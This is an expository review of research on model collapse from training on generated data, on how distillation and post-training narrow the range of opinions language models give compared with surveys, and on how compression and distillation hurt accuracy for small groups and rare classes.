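Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance. They attribute both stages to errors from finite samples, models too limited to represent the distribution, and imperfect training procedures.

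Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it read each block of 64 tokens and write the next 64. These continuations became the next model's training set, which was as large as the original. Over the generations, perplexity on the original test articles rose from 20 to 28, which is clearly worse but still far below the model's 115 before any fine-tuning. In a second version, each generation also kept a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The retained text may not explain the whole difference, because this version also used ten passes through the data instead of five.

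One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on architecture, while the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The proof concerns chance alone, but the experiment also involved bias, because its models generated text with beam search in every round. The result is good evidence that a chain of beam-search datasets deteriorates, but much weaker evidence that a chain of random samples does.

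Later generations of models produced more text that was very likely under the first model, but also a longer tail of text that the first model would almost never have produced. Errors were replacing rare human text. A measure that only counts unusual outputs could therefore stay high while the rare human text disappeared.

### Disagreement over the word "collapse"

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers switch between definitions of model collapse, sometimes within one paper. They credit Shumailov and colleagues with explicitly defining early and late collapse, but find that the results in the Shumailov paper fall under several definitions, and that its language experiment uses a fourth.

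*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) lists four phenomena that share the name: test error that grows without limit, collapse to one or a few modes, collapse to uniformity, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. Some of these definitions describe opposite changes, since collapse to one mode lowers entropy and collapse to uniformity raises it. Early collapse is the definition that matters most for minority views, and a model can lose its tail without meeting any of the other definitions.

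Critics also object that the experiments are unrealistic. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues for the point that catastrophic increases in test loss are often an artefact of replacing all the training data in every round. Developers have little reason to throw away their human text each time they train a new model.

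### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether collapse depends on that choice. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. The next model learned either from the new set alone or from all the sets so far, including the original. The table shows test loss on stories like the originals, where lower is better.

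| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Loss rose in every setting when new model output replaced the older text, and fell slightly when the output was added to it. Accumulating text also gives later models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the data but generated a larger set each round. The fourth model's loss was 2.18 in this control, compared with 2.39 under ordinary replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Extra data therefore accounts for about a third of the difference between replacement and accumulation, and keeping the older text accounts for the rest.

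The two temperatures allow a rough comparison of sampling bias with other sources of error. By the tenth model, replacement had raised the loss by 1.1 at a temperature of 1.0 and by 8.0 at 0.3. In these experiments, most of the damage at the low temperature came from sampling bias.

For a simple case, linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove why accumulation works. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ rounds the total is $n$ times the first round's. With accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks by $1/i^2$. The total is then

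$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first round's error, however many rounds follow. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthens results of this kind for regression and for fitting bell curves, and shows that collapse occurs unless developers retain data or generate enough more of it each round. For bell curves, a formula from Kazdan and colleagues puts the long-run loss of variance under accumulation at less than 2% with just 100 samples per round.

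These proofs cover chance but not bias, and the street example shows how much difference bias makes. The table below assumes that every student learns the shares in its training data exactly and that every model writes at a temperature of 0.8.

| Training data for each new model | "Weekends only" after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's replies only | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.000001% |
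| Original replies plus those of all models so far | 8.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Half original replies, half latest model's | 8.4% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

Accumulation slows the decline, but the share of "weekends only" replies keeps falling because the original replies make up a smaller part of the data each round. Keeping a fixed proportion of original text in each round stops the decline at a level that depends on that proportion. The share settles at about 7% when half the text is original and at about 1.5% when a tenth is. Avoiding collapse therefore doesn't guarantee that a minority view is preserved.

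Accumulation may also fail if generated text is added too fast. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss image experiments by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell even though the data accumulated. The decline seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much generated data as the existing collection held. At that rate, the original data's share of the collection falls to a third after one round, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three.

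Even with a stable mixture, further progress can take more data. Jarvis and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which roughly 1% synthetic data is enough, at large scale, to keep bigger datasets from bringing proportional improvements. In one theoretical model, cutting test loss by a factor of ten normally takes ten times as much data, but takes a hundred times as much if a tenth of the data is synthetic. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result that error stays bounded, which can be true even if extra data helps less.

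### Why average loss can stay stable while the tail disappears

By the fourth model in the accumulation experiment, the original stories made up a quarter of the training data. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would give each original story at least a quarter of the probability it would have without the generated stories. Its loss on a whole story would therefore rise by at most $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Test loss is an average per token, so for a 200-token story the rise would be at most 0.007.

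If none of the generated stories contained a certain kind of plot, that plot would have become four times rarer in the model's own writing, but the average loss would hardly change. The stable losses are good evidence that the models could still predict the original stories, but they don't show how often the models would write each kind of story.

The choice of data makes the gap harder to see. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" data, the TinyStories collection, in language suited to a kindergarten child, so it contains much less rare material than human writing on the open web.

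Gerstgrasser and colleagues could observe the tail more directly when they trained an image model on photographs of faces and added its output to the training data over several rounds. Test loss rose far more slowly than when each round's output replaced the earlier data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. It could still represent these details, since it reproduced glasses and hats accurately when given test photographs to reconstruct. A developer who checked only reconstructions would therefore have missed the change.

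### Filtering by an incomplete reference

A good filter removes errors before the next model can learn them, so developers often propose filtering to prevent collapse. But a filter that selects by a narrow measure of quality adds the same bias every round. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* shows that this can undo the benefit of accumulating data across rounds.

In its simulations, a simple statistical model generates points, and a filter keeps those closest to a fixed target that differs from the true centre. Under simplifying assumptions, the spread of the accumulated data shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. In tests with four kinds of distribution, the spread after 200 rounds was 95–104% of its original value when data accumulated without the filter, and less than 15% when the filter was used.

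One of the distributions had groups of unequal size. The table shows the smallest group's share after 200 rounds.

| | 100 samples per round | 300 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data added, no filter | 27.9% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Data added, filtered | 16.5% | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Data replaced, no filter | 0% | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Data replaced, filtered | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

These results show the effects of both chance and bias. Without a filter, replacement eliminated the smallest group at 100 samples per round but preserved most of it at 500, as one would expect if chance was responsible. With a filter and accumulation, more samples made almost no difference. The remaining 16% probably overstates what survived, because the overall spread had fallen to 7–14% of its original value, so the groups must have moved much closer together.

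Filters based on local data had mixed effects in experiments with image generators, where ten organisations each held a skewed part of the data. After ten rounds, three such filters left less coverage of everyday objects (0.35 to 0.47) than random selection did (0.48), but more coverage of faces (0.46 to 0.51, compared with 0.28 for random selection). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* attributes the result for faces to their regular structure, since even a skewed set shows what a face looks like. Its proposed remedy, which combines the organisations' references without sharing the raw data, gave better coverage than the local filters on all three image collections.

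A small experiment with text had a similar result. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the generated news summaries that best matched a reference set containing only technology stories. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected summaries. Most of the drop came in the early rounds. The experiment covers only one topic and one model, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how common the problem is.

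### Does unfairness appear before other damage?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied how repeated training affects people who are in the gender minority in their occupation. They report that gender bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear, which would make it a useful early warning.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on about 28,000 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a new biography after seeing three human examples. A control model trained on the human biographies in every round.

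To measure bias, the researchers gave each model a person's biography and asked it to choose between the person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For every profession, they compared accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then combined the differences into one figure, the gender gap. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows both measures in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text.

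| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | not tested | not tested |

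The first round supports the claim, since the gap in the seeded version widened by 2.7 points while MMLU stayed about the same. After that, the order is much less clear. Between rounds 1 and 3, the gap hardly moved while MMLU fell by more than six points, and the largest rise in the gap came in round 4.

In the few-shot version, the gap peaked in round 2 and had almost returned to its starting level by round 5. But the model's MMLU score had also fallen to the level of random guessing, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so it hadn't become fairer in any useful sense. An auditor who checked only the gap in round 5 would have missed this damage.

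MMLU also fell by 7.5 points in the control, which was trained on human text, so much of the decline probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The gap, however, never exceeded 13.2 in the control and was above 13.2 in all ten synthetic rounds in the table. After round 4, the seeded model and the control had similar MMLU scores, but the gap was 20.4 in the seeded model and 12.6 in the control. These results better support the claim that model-written text increases gender bias than the claim that bias appears first.

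Another set of runs, in which each round restarted from the same earlier checkpoint so only the training text passed from one generation to the next, gives the early-warning claim more support. With seeded text, the gap reached 17.5 after one round, with no drop in MMLU. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 and MMLU was still 39.1.

Proskurina and colleagues also point out that perplexity improved as bias grew. But they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become more predictable. It doesn't show that the models were getting better at human language.

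The results for individual professions are noisy. In the seeded table above, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points over five rounds, as one would expect if male nurses were becoming rarer in the data. In the runs that restarted each time, the same advantage went from 8 to 49 and back to 12 points in three successive rounds. With one small model and no measure of variation between runs, changes of two or three points in the overall gap are weak evidence.

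### An argument about small communities

Jarvis and colleagues argue that collapse particularly threatens low-resource communities, by which they mean those with little text online or without the money and computing power to collect data and train large models. Their position paper doesn't test the claim.

Generated text can more easily overwhelm human text in a language that has little of it. If developers add nine million generated words to a corpus of one million human words, the result is 10% human. Adding the same amount to a billion human words would leave the corpus 99% human. In the street example, a view that starts at 10% eventually settles at about 1.5% when a tenth of each round's data is original, but it would barely change if 99% were original.

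Jarvis and colleagues also point out that collecting human text is expensive, which may push small communities towards synthetic text even though they have the most to lose from it. Automated filters may mistake uncommon or reclaimed language for errors or machine output. The simulations with incomplete references make such filtering mistakes more plausible, but they did not filter text in a real minority language.

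Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in practice may be better than the theory predicts. Research on iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the previous one's output, suggests that repetition can make a language more regular and easier to learn. In a theoretical model, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that such chains can stabilise on a structured dataset instead of degrading. But a stable chain might not preserve rare expressions. Jarvis and colleagues note that languages in these experiments and models can become less expressive and lose distinctions between similar things.

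### One distillation step compared with a loop

Ordinary distillation has one generation, and the student has usually learned from human text before training on the teacher's output. One step at a temperature of 0.8 reduces "weekends only" to 6.8%, which is a real loss but far from collapse. The proofs that one answer displaces all the others apply only after many rounds without fresh human data.

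Logit distillation largely avoids chance losses as well, if the developer uses the teacher's full probabilities. The choice of divergence can still introduce bias.

The loss caused by a model's limited capacity can be as severe after one distillation step as after many generations. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model is too limited to represent its data, and there are no other errors, the damage occurs only in the first generation. Later models of the same kind can copy the simplified distribution perfectly. A small student therefore suffers this loss as soon as it is distilled from a large teacher, and a developer who distils a large model into a medium one and then a small one may cause it twice.

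Distillation starts to resemble a loop when student models become teachers or when developers keep training on the outputs of one another's models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied the long-term effects of doing this deliberately. Studies of a single model and its descendants may not predict those effects well, because a model from another family could restore an answer that the first had lost, or could lack it too.

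The first round of training on generated data can do most of the damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeatedly trained a model that generates molecular structures, replacing the data each time, the rounds after the first added little damage.

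## Does a student express a narrower range of opinions than its teacher?

No published study appears to have asked a teacher and its distilled student the same opinion questions and compared their full answer distributions, so the evidence is indirect. One experiment shows that students pick up a little of their teacher's political and religious leanings. Other studies show that the kinds of models that developers use as teachers already give a much narrower range of answers than people do. Much of the loss may therefore happen before distillation.

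### Inheriting a teacher's lean

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of teachers to favor opposing opinions. They took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. To make each teacher, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of the two groups' answers. In one pair, the first teacher's top answer matched the Democratic majority on 72% of questions and the second's on 26%. These figures exclude questions where the teacher's top answer matched neither group's majority.

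The students' training data contained no opinion questions. Each student learned from a teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from one source (common-sense puzzles, general knowledge or school mathematics). The researchers then gave the opinion questions to students whose teachers leaned in opposite directions. For each pair of models, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, in how often they sided with the first group.

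| | Questions from the teachers' training | Other opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama student, 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| OLMo student, 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen student, 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The students' gaps were 2% to 13% as large as their teachers', but they were in the same direction for every student model, task source and pair of groups. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gap, because retraining the same kind of model as the teachers with a different random seed typically changed its score by 1 to 8 points.

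Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a teacher biased towards a particular animal passed on the preference through data that never explicitly mentioned the animal. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher and student don't need to share an architecture, a size or a pre-training corpus for this to happen.

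A student can have no overall lean and still express only one view on each question. This would happen if it always gave the Democratic answer on half the questions and always gave the Republican answer on the other half. The smaller gaps in the table therefore don't mean that the students' answers were more varied than the teachers'.

A student would probably inherit much more from a teacher's replies to opinion questions. The teachers' own training gives some idea of how much. When 60% of the fine-tuning examples gave the Democratic answer, the model's answers matched the Democratic ones on 72% of questions. Across three models and three pairs of groups, plain fine-tuning exaggerated the imbalance in the data by 13 to 17 points on average. Adding five times as many general-knowledge examples didn't remove the effect.

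Part of this exaggeration comes from counting only top answers. If a model learned a 60/40 split exactly on every question, its top answer would still always be the 60% one. When Liu, Xu and colleagues compared full distributions instead, the exaggeration shrank, most of all for plain fine-tuning, but didn't disappear.

### How models' answers compare with surveys

Researchers have compared language models' answers with opinion surveys since at least 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to write replies that people prefer. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises the two studies as evidence that this training concentrates probability on a few answers.

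More recent models still give a narrower range of answers than people do. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, gave World Values Survey questions to three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. By their measure, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, while the models' probabilities for the answer options averaged between 0.17 and 0.51. When asked to write out what percentage of people would choose each option, the models gave percentages with an entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, slightly higher than that of the real answers.

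A model can describe a wider range of opinions than its own answers express. Ordinary distillation trains the student on those answers, so it passes on the narrower range. The student learns the wider range only if someone asks the teacher what percentage of people hold each opinion and includes the replies in the training data.

The written percentages may also overstate how much a model has learned about a country's opinions. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched one model's percentages, Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is split almost evenly across the options, so a model that gives each option a similar percentage will match it well even if it has learned nothing about the country.

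*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "majority-default collapse" for models that settle on a single answer when people's opinions are widely spread. Opinions are often spread this way in GlobalOpinionQA, which has 28,763 combinations of country and question. In 56.8% of them, there is no answer that more than 60% of respondents chose. In those cases, a model that always gives the most popular answer leaves out the views of at least 40% of respondents.

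Wu and colleagues tried to widen the range of answers four open models gave without retraining them. They had a model invent several perspectives for each of many demographic groups in a country, obtained an answer distribution for each perspective, and averaged the results. The distance from the real survey answers, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.32–0.42 to 0.27–0.29. Asking the models to consider several viewpoints before answering made the match worse for three of the four.

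The size of this improvement depends partly on how Wu and colleagues measured the answers. They read the models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which would turn the street teacher's 70/20/10 split into practically 100/0/0. At that setting, the answers to a single prompt will look very narrow, so averaging over many prompts will look like a large gain.

The format of a question also affects the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested three ordinary assistant models with five versions of the same survey questions. On about half of the questions, the models chose a different answer when the options were reversed than they did in the other versions. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that 31 of the 44 models gave more generic answers when they had to reply in JSON, a format that software can read easily. A survey that uses only one format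 may therefore measure a habit of picking certain positions in the list, or the effect of the format, along with the model's range of opinions.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Survey questions offer a fixed list of answers, whereas users mostly ask open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had sent to a chatbot. They picked 100 and had each of 25 models respond to every request 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

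The researchers compared replies by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of combinations of model and request, the model's replies to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and one version of GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

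The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the replies formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They argued that this uniformity could narrow human thought and creativity in the long run.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics, and reanalysed 2,150 of the original replies. Three clustering methods mostly found more than two clusters in both sets. The researchers then had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original replies and 80.5% of the new ones. Weaving appeared in 3.3% of the original replies.

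This corrects the description but doesn't show that the replies were diverse. One idea dominated even more than a picture of two clusters suggests, and the rest included many rare ideas. Most of the rare ideas in the new replies came from five models that offered a list of metaphors. Of the replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a poor guide to open-ended questions in general.

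Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is to the baseline. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length, so they will look more alike than replies to unrelated requests even when their ideas differ. The researchers therefore measured how similar replies to the same request are when their ideas differ. They identified these pairs in two ways: by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

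| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (model's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, Jiang and colleagues' pairs | not given | 61% |

A real effect remains against the stricter baseline, with the original pairs passing the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But two replies with a similarity of 0.7 or 0.8 don't necessarily say the same thing. "The town should close its main street to cars" and "The town should not close its main street to cars" share nearly all their words, and an embedding may well place them close together.

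The original study also had no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be accurately copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's replies to three requests, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether better prompts could increase variety. Jiang and colleagues had tried a sampling method designed to do this, found that it helped little, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. In the current version of their paper, they describe changes to training as only one part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

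That rewording nearly tripled one measure of the embeddings' spread, from 44 to 120. Among the replies that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable replies roughly doubled. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been in wording.

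One-word answers avoid this problem because they leave almost no room for varied wording. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on 44 models from more than a dozen developers. They produced "serendipity" 41% of the time when prompted for any word, and "oak" 94% of the time when prompted for a tree. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a larger test, ranked 105 models by how unusual their answers were. The top model gave something other than the most common answer 73% of the time, compared with only 47% for the model in fifteenth place.

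These results are good evidence that models from different developers share many defaults. They are weaker evidence about opinions, because naming a tree doesn't express one. A model could always say "oak" and still split its answers on closing the street in the same proportions as the town's residents.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing begins before post-training. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to versions of four open models saved after each stage of post-training. Replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, with average similarities above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the similarity only slightly. If the narrowing does begin before post-training, a developer could not fully avoid it by using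 a base model, one with only pre-training, as the teacher.

Similarities just above 0.7 are weak evidence of shared ideas, given Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline. The experiments on metaphors are more informative because Fortier and colleagues counted the ideas directly. They fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 general examples, including 30 metaphors about topics they didn't plan to test. The resulting model used one comparison clearly more often than any other for four of the five test topics, although the fine-tuning data contained none of those comparisons.

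Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor about each test topic to the data. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's share of replies rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the share reached only 1% to 12%. Metaphors about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference from pre-training but can't introduce a new one.

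Their follow-up test weakens the second half of that conclusion. The model learned an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Distillation datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of a teacher's replies, so an unusual answer that the teacher favours could easily appear often enough for a student to adopt it.

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without fine-tuning. When the prompt was just the start of a sentence about time, the models completed it in varied ways. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, as an assistant might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of replies, and OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The base models could therefore already produce both the common comparisons and a wider range of answers, and post-training seems to make the narrow range the default.

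Preference training may affect opinions more than metaphors. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured each model's confidence on survey questions, from 0 for an even spread over the options to 1 for certainty. When the training data was evenly divided between two groups' answers, plain fine-tuning produced a confidence below 0.25. Adding direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to give a chosen answer more probability than a rejected one, raised it to about 0.7. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.7 means the model gives one option roughly 95% of the probability.

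This doesn't contradict Fortier and colleagues' finding that preference training changed little, because they compared the overall similarity of long replies. Long replies can stay about as similar to each other after preference training even if the model becomes much less likely to ever take the less favoured side. Preference training also relies on judgements that are least reliable where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well on replies that divided the raters.

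When Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models to reason before answering, the models mostly stopped exaggerating imbalances in the data, but their confidence in the final answer was close to 1 even when the data was balanced. A model might reach different conclusions on different attempts and still give each one a probability near 1. To measure the range of opinions of a reasoning teacher or student, a researcher would have to sample many complete replies instead of reading the answer probabilities at the end of one.

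Distillation's own effect depends on the method. In pre-training, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that most successful students became less confident while their predictions improved, as one would expect from Zucchet and Linderman's entropy identity. But *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that students that learned from a single sampled reply to each prompt had narrower distributions than their teachers. Using several replies to each prompt reduced this narrowing.

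Memorisation is one possible reason, because a student that trains on the same small dataset several times may learn the one answer it saw for each prompt instead of how often each answer appears across similar prompts. Neither study measured opinions, so how much distillation narrows them remains unknown.

### From narrow teachers to similar students

A student may express a narrow range of opinions because its teacher already does. If preference training has moved the street teacher to 95/4/1, the teacher's share for "weekends only" is 1%, which is 19 points below the townspeople's 20%, and a student that matches the teacher will have the same gap.

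The surveys support the first step, that assistant models give a narrower range of answers than people, although the size of the gap depends on the question format. The second step, that a student copies its teacher's distribution, is true by definition for a perfect student. A real student makes errors, which could widen or narrow the distribution. No experiment has yet measured which happens with opinions.

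The idea that shared teachers make many models alike is more speculative. If several companies distil from the same teacher, their students could inherit the same gaps, and a user who consulted several assistants would get less variety than expected. Suppose five students of one teacher each answer "weekends only" 2% of the time. Asking each one once gives about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. If one of the five had a different teacher and gave the answer 40% of the time, the chance would be about 45%.

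The subliminal learning results show that students can pick up a teacher's preferences even from unrelated data, which makes this scenario plausible. But in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, the students, whose training data contained no opinion questions, inherited only a small part of the lean. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or text generated by other models could explain why different companies' models resemble each other, but they didn't test either.

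Similar pre-training text could produce the same resemblance without any shared teacher. In Fortier and colleagues' tests, all three base models, each from a different developer, most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found that models' default words varied by language, with "sun" in Spanish and Russian and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. This suggests that the defaults come at least partly from the text available in each language, and not from one teacher model's defaults in English.

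Students of the same teacher can also differ from one another. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* found lasting differences between students that started from slightly different random weights.

To separate these explanations, researchers could distil each of two teachers with different opinions into several base models from different families, using the teachers' replies to ordinary requests, including some about contested issues. If students of the same teacher ended up more alike than students built on the same base model, shared teachers would be a likely cause of the resemblance. Asking the students and teachers the GlobalOpinionQA questions would also provide the missing comparison between them.

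## Do students serve small groups and languages worse?

A student model can produce a full range of opinions and still translate badly into Yoruba, or make more mistakes about one group of people than another. Distillation widened such gaps in some experiments and narrowed them in others, and you usually can't tell which happened from overall accuracy.

### How an average hides the loss

When a group supplies 2% of a test, a 20-point drop in its accuracy takes only 0.4 points off the total. If the teacher scored 80% for every group, the student's total is

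$$0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 79.6\%$$

A gain of about 0.4 points on the other questions would cancel the loss in the overall score. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by more than a point. Reporting the group's accuracy separately helps, but the group has only 20 questions, so the 20-point drop amounts to four answers. Developers need both separate scores and extra test questions for small groups.

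### Pruning and quantization came first

Research on this problem began with ways of shrinking a model other than distillation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

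Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points, from 76.7% to 75.9%, but affected 170 classes. Removing 90% lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and affected 637 classes. One form of 8-bit quantization lowered it by only 0.2 points but affected 119. The significance test has a false alarm rate of 5%, so about 50 classes would seem affected by chance. The 58 classes flagged for 16-bit quantization are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but the larger counts are convincing.

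Some of the affected classes did better than average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, so the damage was concentrated in relatively few classes. Hooker and colleagues also traced the damage to individual images by comparing the predictions of pruned and unpruned models.

### Distillation's gains are uneven too

A distilled student receives extra information from its teacher, so it might not lose accuracy in the same places as a pruned network. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared ImageNet students trained with and without a teacher. The table shows how much distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points, on average and for each model's ten worst classes.

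| Teacher's layers | Student's layers | All classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| 50 | 34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| 34 | 34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| 50 | 18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| 34 | 18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| 18 | 18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The worst classes lost accuracy in every row, even where the average rose. For a student of a given size, a larger teacher did less harm. The figures are noisy because ten ImageNet classes have only 500 test images in total, so a two-point drop is ten images. The ten worst classes may also differ between models.

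On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 equally common classes, distillation improved accuracy even on the worst class. Lukasik and colleagues then removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. With this imbalance, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. In a collection with ten classes and the same imbalance, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.4 points. Rarity alone doesn't predict a loss, since a network can learn some classes from a few images.

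Lukasik and colleagues blame confidently wrong teachers. They sorted the 100 unequal classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. Confident errors are worse than the uncertainty that slowed factual learning in He and colleagues' study, because they push the student towards a particular wrong answer.

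Their remedy gives the teacher a separate weight for each class $y$:

$$\alpha_y = \max\left(0,\; \text{average of } \left[\,t_y - \text{mean probability of the other classes}\,\right]\right)$$

With 100 classes, a teacher that assigns 90% probability to the right class gets a weight of about 0.9, and one that assigns it 1% gets a weight of zero, so the student learns from the labels instead. On the unequal classes, this weighting raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%. The method needs labelled examples to measure how good the teacher is on each class, and such examples are hardest to find for the classes that most need the correction.

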